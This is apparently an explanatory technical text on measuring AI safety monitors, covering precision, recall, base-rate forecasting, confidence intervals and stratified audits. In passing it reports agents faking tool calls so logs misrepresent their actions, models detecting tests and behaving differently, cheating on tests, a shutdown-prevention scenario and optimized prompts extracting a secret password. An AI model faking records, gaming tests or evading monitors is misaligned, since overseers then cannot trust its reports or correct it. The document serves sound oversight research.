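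Filters lower recall, but they usually raise precision. Anthropic's filtering stage removes 95% of first-stage flags. Suppose the monitor in the example has a false-positive rate of 1%, and the filters keep 70% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. Recall falls from 90% to 63%, while the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.05%, so the likelihood ratio rises from 90 to 1,260. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision is 0.9% for the monitor's flags and 11% for the transcripts that reach reviewers. A precision calculated from one stage's recall and the other stage's false-positive rate would be wrong for both stages.

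Some activity never goes through a monitor. In April 2026 the Anthropic monitor in the table read a quarter of the tool-using steps from the most common agent setups and 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, plus anything a companion monitor had flagged. Anthropic likens the gaps to a fixed reduction in recall. If the unread traffic is a random sample, real cases and false alarms fall by the same proportion and precision doesn't change. If agents misbehave more in the unread traffic, the base rate among monitored items is lower than the overall rate, and precision projected from the overall rate will be too high.

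A transcript can also be wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how agents in the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face learned to fake their tool calls, so the recorded commands and outputs no longer matched what the agents did. A planted transcript always contains the misbehavior being tested, so it can't show how often a monitor would miss misbehavior that the log doesn't record.

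OpenAI also offers as evidence that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently reported. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. For example, if employees report the 20 obvious cases out of 100 real ones, and the monitor flags those 20 plus 20 of the 80 subtle ones, its agreement with employees is 100% but its recall is 40%. The agreement rate would estimate recall only if the cases employees noticed were no easier for the monitor to catch than the rest.

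GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of planted attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. An outsider could multiply these to estimate the end-to-end detection rate. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring it directly by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of AI agents and counting how many get past both monitors and people. US airport security already projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results are known only to the examiner. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on the people who review AI monitors' flags. They also caution that such tests probably overstate detection, since both people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

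Precision calculated on live traffic has to exclude planted cases. If reviewers read 50 transcripts, of which 5 are planted and 1 is a genuine case, precision is 1 in 45, or about 2%. Including the planted cases would raise it to 6 in 50, or 12%.

### How realistic the cases are

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily a model can tell an artificial transcript from a real one. They studied Petri, an auditing tool in which an auditor model invents a situation to see how another model behaves. A judge model read pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and tried to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would have a win rate of about 50%.

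The average win rate was 4.6% across five scenarios that tempted a coding model to cheat on a test, with ten audits each. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised it to 32.8%, but the judge still identified the audit about two times in three. The comparison set was only 25 coding sessions, all from one researcher's own work.

The study didn't test monitors, but its result is a reason to distrust recall measured on planted cases, because the details that gave the audits away to the judge would be visible to a monitor too. If a monitor flags 95% of cases that look artificial and 60% of otherwise similar cases that don't, a test made entirely of artificial-looking cases will measure recall as 95% when the real figure is 60%. A developer can check for this by building harmless transcripts in the same artificial way. If the monitor flags them more often than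 ordinary traffic of the same kind, it is probably reacting to how they were made.

Recall on planted cases can also be lower than recall in ordinary use. A skilled person who spends weeks looking for ways past a monitor may produce attacks that are harder to catch than those of a model that misbehaves without planning.

Using real materials doesn't always raise the win rate much. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real transcripts of harmful requests for tests when it compared them with other real transcripts. Serious misbehavior is so unusual that even a real example can look staged, so a low win rate doesn't necessarily mean the details are poor.

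### Forecasting how often a model misbehaves

If a developer tests 1,000 queries, takes one answer to each and sees no misbehavior, the rule of three shows only that the rate is likely below about 1 in 330. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same queries by measuring how close each one comes to producing the behavior. The method has six steps.

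1. Draw a test set of queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behavior. This can mean sampling many answers, or calculating the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
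4. Take the ten highest scores and work out the survival probability S for each, meaning the share of queries that score at least that high. With 1,000 queries, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
5. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through those ten points.
6. For a deployment of n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b) / a. Then convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

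The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the distribution of these extreme values approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which ln S is nearly a straight line at high enough scores.

For example, if the fitted line gives an elicitation probability p of 1 in a million for the top hundredth of queries and 1 in 10,000 for the top thousandth, then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Each further tenfold increase in queries divides −ln p by 1.5 again.

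| Queries | Elicitation probability that about one query should exceed |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The worst query in the test would almost never produce the behavior, but the worst of a million queries would produce it about once in 15 attempts.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with Claude models from 2024. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on much larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the highest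 probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would show the behavior, a quantity more closely related to the base rate. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

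Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because this takes little compute, but a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled full answers and searched them for key terms. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, although a model's answers to these questions may not match what it does as an agent.

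The deployments in these experiments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further, but they had no way to check a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion, which spans six orders of magnitude. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt or users who find new uses for a model.

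Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that fitting a line to the ten highest scores biases the forecasts toward too much risk, for almost any combination of test and deployment size that a developer would choose. Part of the reason is probably that the fit treats noisy scores as exact, which makes the line too shallow, so extending it gives scores that are too high. The shape of the distribution can add to this error or partly cancel it. In real chatbot conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum found that this shape varied a lot with the quantity measured and the sample size.

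Forecasts can be much too low when a small group of queries has a high failure rate and the test set contains none of them. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract it, and a few were strings that an algorithm had optimized to do so. For one password, the line fitted to ordinary prompts predicted that the worst prompt in deployment would have about a 35% chance of getting the password. The actual chance was about 93%. In a second example, a navigation task, the dangerous group made up 0.15% of cases. A test set had about an 86% chance of missing the group, while a deployment had about a 95% chance of including it.

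The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its failures follow a more predictable pattern. In the password task, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. However, the model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers had designed the dangerous group themselves.

Another difficulty is that a model that recognizes tests may have lower elicitation probabilities in a test than in real use. Kissane and colleagues developed their realism measure mainly because of this problem. When they made the audits more realistic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less often, but they warn that other models or more convincing audits could give a different result.

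The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behavior from a model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes it. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was independently active 1% of the time, the estimate would be 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is too small to confirm by sampling. In the center's experiments by then, the approach had not outperformed methods based on importance sampling, which draws rare inputs more often and adjusts the estimate to correct for the oversampling.

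### Where the forecasts enter the precision formula

All of these forecasts concern the monitored model's behavior, so they supply only the base rate in the odds formula, not the monitor's recall or false-positive rate.

Even the base rate takes some further calculation. If R is the forecast chance of at least one case in n queries, and no single query has a high elicitation probability, then

base rate ≈ −ln(1 − R) / n

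A 50% chance of at least one case in 100,000 queries therefore implies a base rate of about 7 in a million. A developer can also estimate the base rate by averaging the elicitation probabilities over all queries, using the fitted line for the rare ones. In the worked example above, this gives about 1.3 in a million. More than 90% of that average comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the extrapolation.

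The monitor and filters from earlier have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,260, so the precision of what reaches reviewers would be about 0.17%. If the forecast base rate is wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, precision could be anywhere from 0.02% to 1.7%. If recall were 40% on realistic cases instead of 63%, precision would fall only to about 0.1%.

Schwarzer and Niekum call over-prediction the safer direction for deciding whether to release a model. But when the forecast is used to estimate a monitor's precision, a base rate that is too high makes the monitor's flags look more trustworthy than they are.

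A missed group has the opposite effect. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 belongs to a group that produces the behavior half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no queries from this group, but the group adds 50 in a million to the base rate, raising it to about 40 times the forecast. Precision would then be about 6% instead of 0.17%, if the monitor caught these cases as often as the others. It may catch them less often, since a developer who didn't know the group existed would not have planted any cases like them.

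The forecast must also cover the same population and count the same event as the monitor. Jones and colleagues generated queries designed to extract dangerous instructions. If such queries were 1% of all traffic and the rest never elicited such instructions, a rate of 1.3 in a million among them would be only 1.3 in 100 million overall. A misuse monitor may also count a request for dangerous instructions as a real case even when the model refuses. Forecasts of harmful answers don't give the base rate of such requests, which depends on what users do.

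## Evidence from checking a random sample of flags

Once a monitor is in use, its owner can estimate its precision by having reviewers label a random sample of its flags. This avoids most of the guesswork in projecting precision from tests. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the only error in the estimate for that set of flags is sampling error.

### Drawing the sample

The owner first fixes the threshold, the unit and the period, and lists every flag the monitor raised under those settings. Suppose there are 2,000 flags. The owner uses a random number generator to pick 200 of them, without repeats, and reviewers label all 200. If 6 are real cases, the estimated precision is 6 / 200, or 3%.

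Reviewers' ordinary working habits can easily make the sample unrepresentative. Reviewers tend to read the highest-scoring flags first. If 42 of the 200 highest-scoring flags are real cases but only 18 of the other 1,800 are, a team that reads only the top 200 will report a precision of 21%, seven times the true figure of 3%. Reading only the newest flags can also bias the estimate. If a software update caused a burst of false alarms this week, the newest flags will make precision for the whole month look lower than it was.

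Reviewers may also skip flags that are hard to judge. Suppose they can't decide about 20 of the 200, and find 6 real cases among the other 180. Leaving out the 20 gives an estimate of 3.3%, but precision within the sample could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the 20 is real, to 13%, if all of them are. Replacing the 20 with easier flags would hide this uncertainty. It's better to spend more time on them, and to report both extremes if some remain undecided.

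The sample should come from the flags, because a random sample of all traffic contains few of them. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, give an illustrative example from Yahoo Mail, where classifiers sort email into categories such as travel and invoices. Editors label 5,000 random emails, of which the classifier had flagged only 160. It was right about 138 of those, so its estimated precision is 86.3%, plus or minus 5.3 percentage points. Labeling 160 randomly chosen flags would have given an equally narrow interval for precision with 4,840 fewer labels.

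### Four intervals for a small count

Let x be the number of correct flags, n the number labeled, p̂ = x / n the estimate, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The textbook method is the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

This formula calculates the standard error from the estimate itself. When a sample happens to contain too few real cases, the estimate is too low and so is the standard error, which makes the interval too narrow.

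The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. It contains every value of precision for which the observed count would be within 1.96 standard errors of the expected count, with the standard error calculated from that value. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

If 6 of 200 sampled flags are correct, the lower limit on the monitor's precision is 1.4%. A monitor with that precision would average 2.8 correct flags per 200, with a standard deviation of 1.65, so 6 is 1.96 standard deviations above the average.

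The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the precision at which reviewers would have a 2.5% chance of finding x or more real cases, and its upper limit is the precision at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding x or fewer. If B(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability, the limits are

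B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) and B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

The fourth method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior distribution, which represents beliefs about precision before the audit, and updates it with the labels. The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, a common choice for someone with little prior information. The interval runs from

B(0.025; x + ½, n − x + ½) to B(0.975; x + ½, n − x + ½)

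Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that precision lies in this range. A confidence interval doesn't support that claim, but the two ranges are often similar.

| Method | 6 correct in 200 | 1 correct in 200 | 0 correct in 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.6% to 5.4% | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.4% to 6.4% | 0.09% to 2.8% | 0% to 1.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.1% to 6.4% | 0.01% to 2.8% | 0% to 1.8% |
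| Jeffreys | 1.3% to 6.1% | 0.05% to 2.3% | 0% to 1.2% |

With 6 correct flags, the last three methods agree well enough for most purposes. Wilson's interval implies that a reviewer should expect to read between 16 and 72 flags for each real case. The normal interval would raise the upper figure to over 150.

If none of 200 labeled flags is correct, the normal interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the monitor is certain never to be right. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which deals with the success rates of AI agents, recommends Wilson's interval partly for this reason. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5%, lower than Clopper–Pearson's 1.8%, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The Jeffreys limit is 1.2%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) consider this too low in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* and replace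 it with 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is the Clopper–Pearson limit.

A single correct flag is also a problem, because the lower limit on precision then depends too much on the choice of method to be informative. The three usable lower limits in the table range from roughly 1 real case in 1,100 flags to 1 in 7,900, a factor of about seven. Brown and colleagues consider Wilson's lower limit too high here and suggest 0.051 / n instead, which is about 0.03%.

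### How often the intervals are right

A method's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have about 95% coverage. If true precision is 1% and reviewers label 200 flags, the Wilson interval has 94.8% coverage, but the normal interval has only 86.5%, mostly because 13% of samples contain no real cases.

A larger sample doesn't reliably fix the normal interval. Brown and colleagues calculated that, for a true proportion of 0.5%, its coverage rises slowly with sample size to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because, at 592 items, the interval from a sample with exactly one success ends just below 0.5% and so misses the true proportion. About 15% of samples have exactly one success. Many textbooks allow the normal interval when the expected number of successes is at least 5, but Brown and colleagues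 showed that coverage can still be as low as 87.5% under that rule, even in very large samples.

Wilson's interval also misses the true value too often when precision is extremely low. With 200 flags and a true precision just under 0.09%, about 16% of samples contain at least one real case, and for all of those samples the whole interval is above the true value. Clopper–Pearson never falls below 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it wastefully conservative for general use. For a monitor that may be right less than once in a thousand flags, the guarantee seems worth the extra width.

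Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reached similar conclusions about language model evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval in large samples.) They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, while Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior did so close to 95% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, also did poorly. The simulated models' true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so few were near either end. An audit of a monitor with very low precision would be a harder case for the normal interval.

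Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested samples of 10 to 250 items and true values of 50% to 95%. At the higher values with fewer than 50 items, the normal interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The results apply equally to low precision, because 5% correct is the same as 95% incorrect. Anglin prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two correct and two incorrect flags to the sample and then applies the normal formula. For 6 correct flags in a sample of 200, it gives about 1.3% to 6.6%.

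### How many flags to label

Anglin also calculated how many items are needed for a 95% Agresti–Coull interval with a given half-width (half the distance between its limits). These are the results for low precision, using the mirror image.

| True precision | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 31 | 93 | 314 |
| 10% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 20% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
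| 30% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many labeled flags, except in the smallest samples. If the monitor raises only 50 flags a month, collecting a sample of 245 takes about five months.

A half-width in percentage points is not much use when precision is very low. Knowing that precision is 1%, give or take 2.5 points, says little about whether reviewers will read 30 flags per real case or 3,000. It is more useful to set the half-width as a fraction r of precision itself. By the normal approximation, the number of labels is then

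n ≈ 3.84 × (1 − precision) / (r² × precision)

For a half-width equal to half the precision, r is 0.5 and the sample must contain about 15 real cases. That takes roughly 500 flags at a precision of 3%, 1,500 at 1% and 15,000 at 0.1%. The monitor with 0.009% precision from earlier would need about 170,000. The formula requires a guess at the precision, which can come from a small pilot audit or a projection. If the guess is too high, the interval will be wider than planned relative to the actual precision, but it will still be valid.

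### This month's flags and next month's

An audit can estimate the share of existing flags that are correct or the share of future flags that will be. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which covers audits of model outputs, estimates accuracy for existing outputs. It treats them as a fixed set of N outputs, each already right or wrong, so the only randomness is in which ones reviewers check.

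Labeling every flag settles this question completely. A partial review reduces the uncertainty by more than the usual formulas suggest, because each labeled flag is one fewer unknown. The standard error shrinks by a factor of

√((N − n) / (N − 1))

If the 200 checked flags, 6 of which were real cases, came from a set of 1,000, the correction factor is 0.89 and Wilson's interval narrows from 1.4%–6.4% to about 1.5%–5.9%. The correction hardly matters if the set has 2,000 or more flags.

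The original interval is the right one for future flags, whose precision remains uncertain even after a full review. If reviewers label all 1,000 flags and find 30 real cases, precision for that set is exactly 3%. But even if the monitor and the kind of traffic stay the same, long-run precision could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1% to 4.3%, because a slightly different month of traffic could have produced a different count.

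Predicting the result of the next audit adds another layer of uncertainty, since that audit will have its own sampling error. Shang and colleagues derive wider intervals for this purpose, to help Yahoo plan its regular checks. When the first audit has n labels and the next will have m, the standard error is approximately

√(p̂(1 − p̂) × (1/n + 1/m))

If an audit of 200 flags finds 6 real cases, or 3% precision, the 95% range for the result of a second audit of 200 extends to about 6.3%. Finding 12 real cases (6%) the next month is therefore only weak evidence that precision has changed. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, which used a precision of 90%, these wider intervals contained the next result 93% to 96% of the time.

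All of these calculations assume that future flags come from the same process as the audited ones, so an audit becomes less informative as models, tools and users change, even if it covered many flags.

### When flags come in clusters

Flags from the same user or agent run tend to have the same label, so 200 such flags contain less information than 200 flags from separate users.

If reviewers draw individual flags at random from a month's list, clustering doesn't invalidate the interval for that month's flags. Clustering does matter if they draw users or runs at random and label every flag from each one, or if they apply the result to future flags, which will come from different users and runs. Anglin similarly distinguishes classifying only an existing collection of texts from classifying texts by new people.

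The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of labeled flags per cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between clusters. Flags from the same user are no more alike than any others if ρ is 0, and all have the same label if ρ is 1. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which replaces n in the interval formulas.

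Suppose the 200 flags come from 20 users with 10 each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the effective sample size is about 36. Wilson's interval widens from 1.4%–6.4% to 0.6%–14%. When there are few clusters, Anglin recommends also multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96 / t)², where t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. With 20 users, t is 2.09 and the interval becomes 0.5%–16%.

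In Anglin's simulations with 20 people, about 30 texts per person and a ρ of roughly 0.1, the Agresti–Coull interval had a coverage of 94.7% with both adjustments and 93.0% with the effective sample size alone.

Clustering can have a much larger effect than that. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used a math benchmark that contains many variants of each problem template. An ordinary 95% interval covered the true score 99% of the time when 100 problems came from 100 templates, but only 51% of the time when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, although the intervals were just as wide. The estimated ρ was 0.74. Multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the clustered samples.

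Qiu estimated ρ from a separate pilot sample. Using the evaluation data alone worked less well. Resampling whole templates, a common way to allow for clustering, gave 85% coverage with 10 templates. On a coding benchmark, this method gave 0% coverage when all the tasks came from one repository, because a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ. A monitor's owner could estimate ρ from earlier audits. That estimate will be rough if the audits contained only a few real cases, so it makes sense to try several values.

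Using the average cluster size can badly understate the design effect when one user accounts for a large share of the flags. If one user has 100 of the 200 labeled flags and another 100 users have one each, the average is about 2 flags per user, which gives a design effect of about 1.5 when ρ is 0.5. The correct calculation replaces m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of flags, which is 10,100 / 200 = 50.5. The design effect is then about 26, so the 200 labels are equivalent to about 8 independent ones.

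Labeling one flag per user avoids the dependence between flags from the same user, but it changes what the audit measures. Suppose one user's script causes 900 false alarms, and 100 other users cause one flag each, 30 of them real cases. Precision per flag is 3%, which determines how much reviewers must read. With one flag per user, it would be about 30%, which is closer to the chance that a flagged user has done something wrong.

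### Choosing the threshold on the audited flags

A monitor's owner often wants to use the audit to improve the monitor, for example by raising the threshold to a score above which most of the labeled flags were correct. The precision measured on those same flags then overstates the new threshold's true precision, because the owner chose the threshold partly on the basis of chance results in the sample.

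Suppose an owner compares ten versions of a monitor, all with a true precision of 10%, by labeling 50 separate flags from each. There is a 73% chance that at least one version will appear to have a precision of 16% or more. Different thresholds for one monitor share many of the same flags, so their errors are correlated, and an overestimate this large is less likely among ten thresholds than among ten versions. But the owner may have hundreds of thresholds to choose from.

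*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan et al., 2020) tested systems that search large datasets for rare items, such as video frames with hummingbirds in them. A fast model scores every item, a slower, more accurate labeler checks a sample, and the system uses that sample to pick a score threshold that appears to meet a precision target. With a target of 90%, a simple version of this method achieved less than 65% precision in over half of 100 runs, and as little as 20% in some. This was partly because the sample came from all items, so it contained few of the rare ones.

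Kang and colleagues corrected for the number of thresholds they tried, but calculated their intervals with the normal approximation. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, found cases in which the corrected method still missed its target more than 75% of the time, when it should have missed at most 10%. Their own method uses bounds that hold in small samples. It works down from the highest threshold, labels enough items to judge each threshold, and stops when thresholds appear to miss the target. The labels come from an expensive language model, so the method guarantees only agreement with that model, including its mistakes.

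The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold with one set of labels and report precision from a fresh random sample of flags above it. If the owner has no budget for a second sample, they can list the candidate thresholds in advance and divide the 5% error rate among them. With 20 candidates, each interval has an error rate of 0.25%, so z rises from 1.96 to 3.02 and the normal interval becomes about 54% wider. The wider intervals are valid for whichever threshold the owner picks, provided each is based on enough flags. *Predictive Value Generalization Bounds* (2020) warns that very high thresholds can have too few items above them, which makes their apparent precision mostly noise.

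### Looking at the results as they arrive

Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for reviewers who label flags one at a time, watch the running estimate, and stop when it looks clear enough. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at a single sample size chosen in advance. If reviewers check the interval at ten equally spaced points, the chance that it misses at least once rises to about 19%, assuming the estimate is roughly normal, and they may well stop at a point where it misses.

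Stopping at the first real case can also bias the estimate upward. Suppose precision is 1% and a reviewer reads flags until the first real case, then reports one divided by the number read. Over many audits, these reports would average about 4.7%, because an early find gives a very high figure and the reviewer stops before reading more flags that would probably lower it.

Always labeling the planned number of flags avoids both problems, but it wastes effort when the answer is obvious early. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. So the owner can check the intervals as often as they like and stop for any reason.

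*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a version that suits an audit of a fixed set of flags. This version starts with a prior probability for each possible number of real cases in the set, and uses Bayes' theorem to update these to posterior probabilities after each label. The interval keeps every number whose prior probability is less than 20 times its posterior probability.

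The number 20 comes from the 5% error rate. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game goes on. The ratio of prior to posterior for the true number of real cases behaves like that gambler's money, so the true number has at most a 5% chance of ever being excluded. A badly wrong prior makes the intervals wider, but the guarantee still holds as long as the prior gives every possibility some probability and the owner chooses it before seeing any labels.

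The freedom to stop checking at any point makes the interval wider. If 6 of 200 flags sampled from a very large set are correct, a confidence sequence with a flat prior runs from 0.4% to 9.5%, compared with 1.4% to 6.4% for Wilson's interval. A prior concentrated on low precision would narrow the confidence sequence if precision really is low. When the set is finite, the interval keeps shrinking as reviewers label more flags and reaches a single point when they have labeled them all.

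Confidence sequences have become popular for audits where each label is expensive. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses them to estimate the share of wrong labels in a dataset, updating the interval after every audited item. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to stop testing a model once its score is accurate enough. An owner who wants to show only that a monitor's precision is above 1% could stop labeling flags once the whole interval is above 1%. If the true precision is 10%, this might take far fewer labels than a fixed sample.

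A confidence sequence doesn't correct for clustering or the choice of threshold. If the owner changes the threshold during the audit, the set of flags changes and the sequence has to start again.

### Cases the monitor missed

An audit of flags can't measure recall, because missed cases are never in the sample. If reviewers find that 190 of 200 flags are correct, precision is about 95%, but the 200 labels would look the same whether the monitor had caught nearly all the misbehavior or one case in a thousand.

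In the Yahoo Mail example, the classifier picked out 160 of the 5,000 random emails, and 138 of those belonged in the category, a precision of 86.3%. But the full sample contained 246 emails that belonged in the category, so the classifier had found only 56% of them. Editors who labeled only the 160 emails it picked out would not have seen the 108 it missed.

A monitor can have high precision because its threshold is set so high that it misses many real cases. Raising the threshold usually removes a larger share of the false alarms than of the real cases, so precision rises while recall falls. If users discover a form of misuse that the monitor never flags, the audited precision doesn't change, however common that misuse becomes.

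## Evidence from stratified samples of all traffic

To find the cases a monitor missed, reviewers have to read some of the items it didn't flag. In a simple random sample of all traffic, nearly everything they read would be harmless. With stratified sampling, the monitor's owner sorts the traffic into strata, usually by monitor score, and draws a separate random sample from each, so reviewers can read a larger share of the suspicious items than of the rest.

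A stratified sample of all traffic lets the monitor's owner estimate recall, the base rate, and what precision would be at a lower threshold. An audit of existing flags can't provide the last estimate, because it excludes traffic that only the lower threshold would flag.

### The estimator and its variance

If stratum h contains N_h of the N items, its weight W_h is N_h / N. Reviewers label n_h randomly chosen items from the stratum and find that a share p̂_h of them are real cases. The estimated base rate is a weighted sum over all the strata:

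base rate ≈ Σ W_h × p̂_h

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over repeated samples. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that this is true even if the scores are poor. Poor scores make the estimate noisier, but human labels still determine what counts as a real case. Every item in a stratum must have the same chance of selection, and the next section covers designs in which the chances differ.

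The variance of the estimate is approximately

Σ W_h² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × p̂_h(1 − p̂_h) / n_h

The first bracket makes the same kind of correction for a finite set as in the previous section. (Wei and colleagues print this correction squared, but the standard formula doesn't square it.)

To estimate recall, the owner multiplies each stratum's size, N_h, by its estimated rate of real cases, p̂_h, then divides the total for the flagged strata by the total for all strata. Averaging recall across strata would make no sense, because recall is 100% in a flagged stratum and zero in an unflagged one.

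### Dividing the labels among the strata

Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the labels equals its share of the traffic. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, illustrates this with a poll of 200 people. In group A, which is 90% of the population, 5% support a policy. In group B, the other 10%, half support it. A simple random sample has a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Polling 180 people from A and 20 from B reduces this to 3.6 points, because neither group can be overrepresented by chance. Polling 160 from A and 40 from B, which is not proportional, reduces it to 3.4 points.

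The last split is close to Neyman allocation, which minimizes the variance for a given total of n labels:

n_h = n × N_h σ_h / Σ N_k σ_k

Here σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is the standard deviation of the labels within the stratum. It is largest when half the items are real cases.

When real cases are rare, proportional allocation hardly helps. Barnett also constructed a population resembling YouTube's video views, in which 0.2% of views are of rule-breaking videos. YouTube's method for dividing 4,000 labels among the strata gives the same result as the Neyman formula.

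| Stratum | Share of views | Share violating | Proportional sample | Neyman sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 3,200 | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 400 | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 200 | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 40 | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 160 | 234 |

The standard error of the overall rate is 0.071 percentage points with a simple random sample, 0.070 with proportional allocation and 0.054 with Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 labels to match the Neyman result. When Barnett split the four scored strata into eight, the standard error fell only slightly, to 0.052.

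Neyman allocation requires a guess at the rates that the sample is meant to estimate. YouTube used the rates from the previous 90 days, and Barnett suggested that a shorter period might be better when rates are changing quickly. Wei and colleagues recommend taking a small pilot sample from each stratum, then adding one imaginary case and one imaginary benign item to each stratum's results. Without the imaginary case, a stratum whose pilot sample contained no real cases would have an estimated σ of zero and get no further labels, even if it contained most of the missed cases.

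The formula minimizes the error in the base rate, which isn't the same as minimizing the error in precision. If the owner only wants to know precision at the current threshold, they should label only flagged items.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor scores 10 million conversations and flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. Reviewers label every flagged conversation, 10,000 of the 99,000 with the next-highest scores, and 1,000 of the remaining 9.9 million.

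| Stratum | Conversations | Labeled | Real cases found | Estimated real cases | Plausible range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Next highest scores | 99,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 99 | 50 to 180 |
| The rest | 9,900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 29,700 |

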